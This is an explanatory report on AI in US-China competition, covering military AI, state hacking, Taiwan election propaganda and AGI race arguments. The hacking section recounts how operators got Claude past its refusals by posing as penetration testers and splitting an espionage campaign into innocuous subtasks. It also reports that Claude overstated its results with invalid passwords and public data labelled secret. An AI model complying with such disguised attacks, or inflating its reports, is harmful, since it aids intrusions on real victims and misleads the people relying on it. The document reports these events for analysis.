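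The PLA's lack of combat experience also leaves it with little data for training AI. Software can learn what an American destroyer looks like from thousands of peacetime photographs, but few show one that is jamming radars, hiding among merchant ships and launching decoys. The PLA tries to fill the gap with simulations and with units that imitate American forces. Both are only as good as its guesses about how Americans would fight. The United States has much more recent combat experience, but not against a large modern navy, so its advantage in data is smaller than that experience suggests.

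There is less evidence for fully autonomous war than for decisive advantage. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found concern locating and tracking things, which leaves the decision to fire with people. But their report largely excludes robots and autonomous vehicles, so it doesn't rule out PLA interest in weapons that choose their own targets. CSET points to an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research on lethal swarms for fighting in cities, possibly in Taiwan. Such research makes limited autonomy plausible, for example a drone that completes its attack after losing contact, but a campaign run without people would require far more autonomy.

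### The opening days

Those who take military AI more seriously can answer that most of these obstacles matter less at the start of a war. Satellites and communications would still be working, and planners would have had years to collect data on fixed targets such as airfields, ports and fuel depots. Missile defences would also face their heaviest attacks then. O'Hanlon thinks AI may be unnecessary against a small attack but indispensable against a salvo of hundreds or thousands. If AI saved most of the aircraft at one base in the first hour, it could affect the following weeks of the war, even if jamming and losses later made the software much less useful.

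Model quality may not decide this contest. Aaron Estes, a former defence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever can connect them to real operations fastest. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul argued in Foreign Affairs that the range and pace of the PLA's experiments are remarkable, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Many cheap trials can teach an army a lot, even if most fail.

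Untested software would also first be used against a real enemy at the start of a war, so its worst mistakes could equally appear then. But the argument that AI would have an early effect is much better supported than the claim that it would give a decisive advantage. The early effect is also worrying because if commanders believe that AI will help them most in the first hours, while its links and data are intact, they have a motive to strike first in a crisis. They could act on that belief even if the software is mediocre.

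## AI-assisted hacking and Chinese state groups

Hackers can use AI against a rival country in peacetime. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a September 2025 campaign run largely by Anthropic's own model, Claude, under the direction of a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and Anthropic confirmed that it succeeded in a handful of cases.

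### How much Claude did

Human operators chose the targets and built software that divided each intrusion into small tasks for copies of Claude. The copies looked for weak points, tested them and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy agency. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators pretended to work for a security firm testing a client's defences, and no single task revealed the whole plan. The operators relied mostly on ordinary security tools that anyone can download. A person still had to approve the main steps, such as moving from studying a network to breaking into it.

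Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. But Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people did the hardest part, which was building the software.

Suppose the intrusions would have taken 1,000 hours by hand and the group spent 500 hours building the software. If Claude did 85% of the intrusion work, it did 850 of the 1,500 hours, or 57% of the whole job. If the group used the software for ten campaigns of the same size, Claude's share would rise to 81%, because the group would build the software only once. These hours are invented, but they show why a first campaign can need a lot of human work and later ones much less. Klein thought the actual campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

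Claude often exaggerated its findings. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic wrote in its first summary that Claude had sent thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

### Doubts and a denial

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are clues such as server addresses that help other organisations look for the same attackers. He also said existing defences could detect the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories but did not want to publish them.

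Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get a model to comply so much more than other users can. Some researchers suspected that the disclosure was a marketing exercise. Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful, but it was also admitting that spies had got around its safeguards.

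The evidence for blaming China is mostly private. Klein cited overlaps with the servers and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence because a careful group could fake them. The overlaps are stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check them.

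Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, a closely monitored American model, when they could build something in private. Saade suggested they wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work, since DeepSeek's models still trailed American ones.

Beijing rejected the accusation. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, was not familiar with the report but criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). A month earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. The ministry said it had evidence but did not include any in its post, Fortune (2025) reported. In both cases, the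 public has to rely largely on the accuser's account.

### The method spreads

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, every class of attacker the company investigated was using similar methods. One group, which the company linked to Russian state espionage, used AI to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

Another group, in Changsha, China, included two undergraduates. It targeted about fifty organisations, examined foreign government networks and used AI to search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. One automated process found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic called the operation espionage, but it named no state sponsor and said the group aimed its hands-on intrusions at victims inside China.

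Anthropic argues that the skill shown in an attack is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind it. A few years ago, an analyst might have taken a highly skilled attack as a sign of government involvement. If Anthropic is right, Washington will have more trouble telling whether Beijing was behind an attack from China, and Beijing could more easily deny involvement when it was responsible.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

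On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day flaws, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. They affected every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Breakthrough*.

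Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave model access to organisations that maintain or protect widely used software. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

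It matters which country gets such a model first. If a Chinese laboratory had built the first model like Mythos, China's 2021 rule on reporting software flaws might have given its intelligence services thousands of flaws in American software before anyone could fix them.

A Chinese equivalent that came soon afterwards would still be dangerous, because a fix protects only those who install it. Suppose software makers fix 90% of the flaws within four months and a typical organisation installs 70% of the fixes. If the Chinese model then found the same flaws, 37% of them (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) would still be usable against that organisation. The figure would be 73% for an organisation that installs only 30% of the fixes.

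Analysts expected the delay to be short. In June, MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported a British government warning that open models could soon hack about as well as Mythos. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that open models were already approaching those of the leading American companies. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chinese officials, including the Communist Party's top intelligence official, also expressed concern about AI's effect on hacking.

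### Chinese models in late 2026

No Chinese laboratory is known to have reached that point first, but the British tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that by November Moonshot was only about five months behind Anthropic in AI hacking capability.

Many attackers seem to care more about price than about having the best model. The best evidence comes from Artex, a free program released in July 2026 that connects to a language model and directs it through the stages of an intrusion. Artex works with both American and Chinese models, but Chinese models were the most common in the copies run by attackers, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Attackers favoured DeepSeek's Flash models because they were capable and fairly cheap, and showed no obvious safeguards when users described an attack as a security test.

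This supports CNAS's judgement in June that Chinese models could already contribute meaningfully to hacking. But it is weak evidence of who the attackers are, since anyone can use a DeepSeek model and the Chinese spies of 2025 used an American one.

### What officials saw in autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. The warning still seemed early in late September, when software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

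That changed in November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the AI programs gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The programs were also easy to detect because they generated a lot of conspicuous network activity, though the NCSC warned that later ones might be harder to detect. It thought that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

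The FBI put more emphasis on speed. With Artex, some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Criminals used it to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another attack hit customers of ConnectWise, an American software company. The FBI alert says this attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further customer accounts, but a version reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reports only attempted sign-ins, which would be much less serious.

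On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. (The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI in general.) The bureau named no victims and did not say how many incidents there had been, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

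Officials described the attackers in general terms, as criminals and state-sponsored groups. The strongest link to Beijing comes from Microsoft, which said that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Artex in the ConnectWise attack, as Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Amazon found several groups with links to China, which could as easily be criminals as spies, using Artex to steal passwords for AI services and then using those services to steal more.

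Reporters have identified Artex's developer as a Chinese security engineer, but this is not evidence of state direction either. The developer said the program was meant for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. In one count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet, about 90% first appeared after the withdrawal, although some belonged to researchers.

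### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because defenders cannot yet rely on AI to act on its own. An attacker's program that guesses wrong can try again, but a hospital's program that wrongly shuts down a network might delay surgery. Even so, the FBI now advises organisations to let software cut off stolen accounts and infected machines automatically and have people review the decision later, because waiting for a person takes too long.

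Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one way in. If a network has 20 possible ways in and its owners have a 95% chance of closing each one, they have only a 36% chance of closing them all. An AI program can try all 20 in minutes. But raising the chance for each to 99% would raise the overall chance to 82%, so defenders gain a lot from AI that finds the last few openings.

The case for defenders rests on fixing flaws at the source. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the update protects every customer who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Project Glasswing also gave software makers a head start, and there are signs that this approach is working. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating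 system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

Attackers' tools are improving too. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the test contained no planted flaw, so the result is harder to dismiss than success on a test designed to be solvable. The NCSC urged organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

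Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, worries about who will get these abilities. His *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that people who spend years learning a dangerous skill usually absorb a code of ethics too, but AI gives the ability to people with neither the training nor the ethics. Schneier doesn't expect companies' safeguards to solve this, because small open models will spread.

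AI could help defenders on average but leave small towns and utilities worse off. Microsoft can fix a flaw within days, but a rural water company may have one technician and equipment it cannot restart without interrupting supply. Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks* describes an earlier British warning of a growing divide between organisations that can afford to defend themselves against AI and those that can't. Respondents to the 2026 survey of American practitioners also singled out water utilities and rural power companies. CISA has responded to recent incidents at state, local and infrastructure organisations, though it is unclear how many of these organisations were small.

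Small targets used to have some protection because they were often not worth attacking. Suppose breaking into a town's network takes a criminal 20 hours, worth $2,000, and one victim in twenty pays a $20,000 ransom. The average return is $1,000, so the attack loses money. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the same attack makes an average profit of $950, even though the town's defences are no worse. The lower cost could also help a government preparing for a war over Taiwan, which would not need the ransom, to keep hidden access to many more utilities near ports and military bases.

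### Which fears the evidence supports

Chinese state hackers very probably use AI. Anthropic and Microsoft each reported a case, a year apart and involving different tools, but outsiders cannot easily check either company's attribution. There is also good evidence that cheap Chinese models help other attackers of any nationality.

People chose the targets in the 2025 campaign, and ThreatRoundup reports that they still do in the attacks the FBI described, so the claim that AI now hacks by itself is exaggerated. The wave of autumn 2026 came from several kinds of attackers and was not a single Chinese offensive. It included thieves looking for money, and the FBI blamed a variety of attackers for the Artex campaigns.

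The fear of sudden, crippling attacks on American infrastructure has the least evidence behind it. In mid-November, a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to flights and trouble at several big banks coincided with the FBI's first Artex alert. Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) found no evidence that Artex caused any of them. The intrusions the FBI described mostly involved stealing data, not cutting off power or water. An AI-assisted attack on a poorly defended utility is plausible, but a country-wide blackout would require successful attacks on many different systems at about the same time.

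Some early sceptics also overstated their case. Beaumont was right that the 2025 hackers used ordinary techniques, and the NCSC found that attackers were still using them a year later. But attacks rose sharply because AI made those techniques easy enough to use on many more victims.

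## AI-made propaganda and Taiwan's elections

Governments can also use AI to influence opinion in a rival country. Respondents to the 2026 survey of American practitioners ranked automated disinformation second among AI threats. Taiwan is the best place to check whether that fear is justified, because it holds free elections, Beijing claims it, and its voters read Chinese. The German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan's Election*, published before the presidential vote of January 2024, said that the language and culture Taiwan shares with China make it an ideal place for China to practise its methods.

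### The 2024 campaign

Beijing's least favoured candidate was Lai Ching-te of the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which rejects Chinese sovereignty over Taiwan. His main opponent was from the Kuomintang (KMT), which is friendlier to Beijing, and a third candidate was from the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP). In December 2023 the fund's analyst Dylan Welch warned of "a surge in AI-generated disinformation", according to The Cipher Brief's *South China Sea Flareups Raise Fears of Wider Conflict* (2024).

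According to Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks*, Taiwan's election was the first time the company had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. Microsoft links several groups that used AI content to the Chinese Communist Party. The most prolific was a network of fake accounts known as Spamouflage or Dragonbridge. On election day the network posted audio clips in which Terry Gou, a billionaire who had left the race in November, seemed to endorse another candidate. Gou had not endorsed anyone, and YouTube acted against the clips before many people heard them.

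The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) reported a bigger effort in *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars* (2024). It found that one network posted at least 490 YouTube videos in a week about a 318-page "secret history" that falsely accused the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, of corruption and promiscuity. AI-generated presenters read some of the text. A second network, which ASPI considered more sophisticated, spread a forged DNA test purporting to show that Lai had an illegitimate child. Fake accounts mentioned the supposed child nearly 20,000 times, including 13,000 times on the eve of the vote.

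Forging a laboratory report doesn't require AI, and most of the other fakes didn't require it either. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Seeing is not believing* found that "cheap fakes", such as an old video clip with a false caption, were still the most common kind of false image or video.

Few people seem to have watched the AI videos. Google found that the "secret history" campaign gained almost no engagement from real users, SecurityWeek reported. The *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) tracked online discussion in the week to 6 January and attributed 1.87% of it to 3,495 suspected troll accounts, some of which may not have been Chinese. But in late 2023 ASPI found another China-based YouTube network that had attracted almost 120 million views with videos that used AI voiceovers and claimed, among other things, that China was winning the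 technology war with the United States.

### Whether it changed votes

Lai won with just over 40% of the vote, against 33.5% for the KMT candidate, but the DPP lost its majority in parliament. *AI-powered disinformation threatens 2024 elections* (2024), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, said that AI disinformation had "already swayed" the presidential race. The OECD states that such entries are not its official view, and the published investigations don't support the claim.

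Microsoft put its findings under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)". Techdirt's *Microsoft warns that China wants to use AI to disrupt elections* (2024) criticized the company for then warning other countries about a method that had just failed. That is a fair criticism of the warning, but Lai's victory doesn't prove that the campaign had no effect, since he might have won by more without it. ASPI was more careful, judging the impact probably minimal but difficult to assess. It thought the DPP more likely lost its majority because voters were unhappy with the cost of living and the party's domestic policies.

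Measuring the propaganda's effect on the vote would require knowing how the same people would have voted without it. If it lowered Lai's vote share by half a percentage point, a poll of 1,000 people would miss the change, because its margin of error is about three points. Comparing people who saw the videos with people who didn't would not isolate the effect either, because those who follow anti-DPP pages probably disliked the party already.

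Tim Niven of Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that investigates Chinese information campaigns, rejects the view that these campaigns failed. His *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War* (2024) describes a representative poll that asked voters whether they had switched parties and why. Among those who left the DPP for the KMT or TPP, the most common reason was a conspiracy theory that DPP corruption had produced dangerous vaccines. People who believed it were also much less satisfied with Taiwan's democracy (a correlation of −0.62).

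This is the best evidence that false stories affected the election, but people who had already turned against the DPP may have adopted the vaccine story as a justification, and the poll did not test the effect of AI. Niven also found that Beijing increasingly lets Taiwanese allies start a story and then amplifies it, which makes Beijing's contribution hard to isolate.

### The elections of November 2026

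Taiwan elected mayors and county chiefs on 28 November 2026. In October, its National Security Bureau said China had spread more than 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false information in nine months, up about 48% (AsiaOne, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*, 2026). Some of the election disinformation was domestic. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reported that police had handled 251 cases by mid-November and referred 145 of them, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation. A senior police official said it was hard to tell whether the material came from China.

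Taiwan also reported nearly 2,700 suspicious accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based network. Officials said such accounts posed as ordinary Taiwanese, then attacked the government and announced that they would not vote. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) reports that Meta removed the accounts but called them "low-quality fake accounts" that had never posted about the election and mostly had no followers. One government report found that 74% of a group of 2,400 accounts listed China as their location, which is inconsistent with posing as Taiwanese. Meta may have caught many of the accounts before they became active.

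Other accounts did find an audience. Officials told Meta that about 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, which drew 2.35 million interactions, or roughly 1,100 per video. On 4 December, the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported Doublethink Lab's finding that posts from 100 suspected China-linked accounts had drawn over 25 million views. That is slightly more than one view per resident of Taiwan, though one person can account for hundreds of views. These figures suggest much greater reach than the 2024 campaign had on YouTube, but they don't measure how many voters changed their minds.

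China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not respond to a request for comment on the Threads accounts, and Beijing has long denied interfering in Taiwan's elections.

Much less is known about the US midterms earlier that month. In August X said it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, of which about 200, or 0.1%, posted against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. X belongs to a group that builds such data centres, so it benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. Little public evidence has emerged of a large Chinese AI campaign to change the midterm results.

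### Four ways AI could help

AI's most obvious contribution is to make propaganda cheaper. In a 2024 study, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Josh Goldstein and colleagues showed 8,221 Americans either real foreign propaganda, articles on the same themes written by the old model GPT-3, or nothing. About 24% of those who read nothing agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. So even GPT-3 could do most of a propagandist's writing. But the study gave participants the articles to read, whereas a real propagandist must first get people's attention.

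AI's second contribution is better language. In 2024, Google noticed awkward phrases in Dragonbridge's videos that suggested machine translation, and some of the network's memes used the simplified characters of mainland China instead of Taiwan's traditional ones. By 2026, at least one Chinese content farm was trying to avoid such mistakes. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post that briefly included its own AI prompt, which asked for a 500-word version in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers. Someone deleted the prompt within two minutes, but it stayed in the editing history.

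AI could also profile individual targets. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University publicised nearly 400 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system that collects social media posts, works out a person's views and habits, writes messages tailored to that person and sends them through realistic fake accounts. The two researchers said GoLaxy had worked on Hong Kong and Taiwan's 2024 election, and had gathered profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The company said it relied on open data and did not specially collect data on US officials.

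The GoLaxy papers are good evidence of the company's ambition and data collection, but weaker evidence that its system worked. A company's own documents may exaggerate what it can do, and the public accounts describe no campaign that used the American profiles. Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab found no proof of this kind of individual targeting when they looked for suspicious accounts in Taiwan in October and November 2026, according to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026).

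They did find the fourth use, artificial personas. *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* (Barnes, 2026) reported that the accounts began with food, animals, celebrities and sexually suggestive pictures. Some spent months building a following on Instagram before introducing politics on Threads. The researchers called some of them "cyberborgs" because they combined AI images with human writing. Some posted only in office hours, which suggests that people were running them. Accounts elsewhere may be more fully automated. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents to create accounts and post with little human help.

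### Why more propaganda may change little

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that the internet already held far more falsehoods than anyone could read, so people's attention and willingness to believe limited the effect of adding more. If a network's posts get five real views each, using AI to write 10,000 posts instead of 500 raises its total views from 2,500 to 50,000, but one popular Taiwanese influencer might reach more people than that in an afternoon.

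Exposure is also concentrated. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the Russian propaganda in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 election. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they were mostly strong Republicans, who needed little persuading. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

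Even people who pay attention are hard to persuade. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaign contact, such as letters and doorstep visits, and estimated that its average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

Conversations with AI now look more effective than those older methods. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points.

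*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a larger British study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, examined what makes chatbots persuasive by testing 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective. Tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point, which is a reason to doubt that GoLaxy's profiles would help much. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false. About 40% of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

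However, evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given details such as an opponent's age and politics, its odds of increasing the opponent's agreement with its side were 81% higher than a human debater's. Without those details, it had no clear advantage.

These experiments overturn the claim that political persuasion by AI is almost impossible, but their participants were paid to take part in a conversation. Moving four points on a scale is also not the same as changing a vote, so the switching rate used here is invented. Suppose that 4% of the people who talk to such a chatbot switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up. Erasing Lai's lead of about 6.6 points would have required 3.3% of voters to switch, so about four-fifths of the electorate would have needed to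 have the conversation. With a lead of half a point, one voter in 16 would be enough.

The censorship already found in some Chinese models could matter more than fake accounts if many voters came to rely on those models for political advice. Users start conversations with chatbots themselves, so a popular chatbot could talk at length with one voter in 16, which a fake Threads account could not easily do.

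### Restraint abroad and weaker defences at home

In the Brookings essays, the political scientist Diana Fu argues that the United States may be more open to foreign interference than ever, even though Beijing's use of AI in American elections has been "quite restrained" compared with Russia's. AI has made it easier to produce divisive material, such as Chinese posts blaming the 2023 Maui wildfires on an American weapon. The US government has also undermined the cybersecurity agency CISA and the State Department office that countered foreign disinformation, and has been reluctant to regulate technology companies.

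Fu's main example of what Beijing could do is its interference in Canada's 2019 and 2021 elections. Beijing relied mostly on methods that did not need AI, including economic inducements, pressure through the Chinese diaspora and long-term ties with its targets. The example supports Fu's concern about interference better than a concern about AI. Fu wants state governments to regulate AI companies and pay for independent fact-checking, as part of a culture of vigilance like Taiwan's. Fu prefers this to simply rebuilding the security agencies, which can violate the rights of Chinese Americans.

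The cuts also make Chinese restraint harder to confirm. With fewer officials looking for foreign campaigns, few reports of Chinese interference in a midterm election could mean either that Beijing did little or that nobody detected what it did.

### What outsiders cannot measure

There is good evidence that Chinese networks use AI to write, translate and illustrate propaganda, and that some of their accounts reached large audiences in Taiwan in 2026. Nobody has shown that this material decided an election. Experts told Chew that the aim is often to spread distrust, so the material may not be meant to elect anyone. Jao points to the "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that fakes are easy to make. A slow loss of trust would be even harder to trace to AI than an election result, because Taiwan's own parties also accuse each other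 of corruption and lying.

Meta and the other platforms could reduce the uncertainty. They know which users saw a fake account's posts before its removal, how long they watched and whether they later shared similar material. If the platforms gave independent researchers access to this data and protected users' privacy, the researchers could compare those users with similar people who happened not to see the posts. Because ballots are secret, they would still have to ask people how they voted and trust the answers.

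## The fear that the first country to build AGI wins

The most sweeping claim about AI and US-China relations is that whichever country first builds AGI, or human-level AI, will gain a lead that its rival can never close.

Transformer reports that members of the Biden administration grew more worried about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The idea of a decisive lead spread through Washington along with predictions that AGI would arrive soon and then improve very quickly. Some of the people involved had studied such scenarios for years. Jason Matheny, who worked on the 2022 chip controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford. He later became head of RAND, which now publishes much of the research on AGI and war.

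### How a short lead could grow

The claim has four steps:

1. A laboratory builds AI that can do AI research as well as the best human researchers.
2. It runs thousands of copies, so its research speeds up.
3. Its rival, which still relies mainly on people, falls further behind.
4. The leading country turns its better AI into weapons and wealth before the rival can catch up.

Suppose an American laboratory completes the first step eight months before a Chinese one, and its research then runs ten times as fast. By the time the Chinese laboratory completes that step, the American one has done 80 months of work at the old pace, so its eight-month head start has become a technological lead of almost seven years. If research only doubles in speed, perhaps because experiments still need scarce chips, the lead grows to 16 months. The lead also shrinks if the Chinese laboratory can copy or steal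 the results.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential account of the last step in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. The leading country would gain swarms of autonomous drones, hacking tools that could cripple much of an enemy's forces, and perhaps impenetrable missile defences.

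Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the country leading in AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination".

Whether the first country to build AGI wins depends on whether economic growth keeps accelerating. Suppose two equal economies each grow 3% a year until one gets AGI and starts growing 30% a year, and the other does the same eight months later. The leader ends up about 17% larger and keeps that lead for as long as both grow at 30%. That is a valuable advantage, but far from world domination. If both economies instead keep accelerating until they double every year, the same eight-month delay leaves the leader more than 50% larger, and the gap continues to widen as growth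 speeds up. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself like this, as opposed to a temporary head start.

Some AI companies also argue that leading in AI matters a great deal. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts that AI will soon be able to alter the balance of power among nations, and says that time to set the terms of the competition is limited. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a possible "eternal 1991", in which the United States and its allies would keep the kind of supremacy they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

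### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give them its highest priority for supplies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

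The comparison with the atomic bomb project is weak when it comes to funding. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) estimates that the bomb project cost about $30 billion in today's dollars. Four American companies planned to spend more than twenty times that in 2026 alone, mostly on data centres. A government programme would therefore matter less for its budget than for the secrecy and central control it could impose on work that companies already do.

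The stronger the case for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, the stronger China's motive to stop it by force. AI Frontiers calls this problem the "Manhattan Trap". If superintelligence would let the United States overpower every rival, Chinese leaders who learn of the programme have to choose between permanent subordination and attacking it. If it would not, the case for the programme is much weaker.

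*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that the United States might lose the race, or that no country might win it. A laboratory that rushes has less time to make sure it can control what it builds, and a superintelligence that escaped control could itself become the dominant power.

A supporter of the commission can reply that American restraint would not stop China. If Beijing went ahead anyway, the United States would face the same dangers without a lead. The strength of that reply depends on what Beijing is trying to build.

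### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that superintelligence could be decisive but rejects the crash programme. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission wrote in 2021 that the United States must win.

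Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast, in Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and so will stop it by force. They expect cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each government would hold back from a sprint to superintelligence because it knew the other could wreck its project.

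In the nuclear version of this idea, a country retaliates after missiles have hit it, which is an unmistakable event. Sabotage would have to come before the event it is meant to prevent, so a government would need to judge when a rival's project had gone too far. An American analyst looking at satellite images of a Chinese data centre cannot easily tell whether it is training a superintelligence or serving Alibaba's customers.

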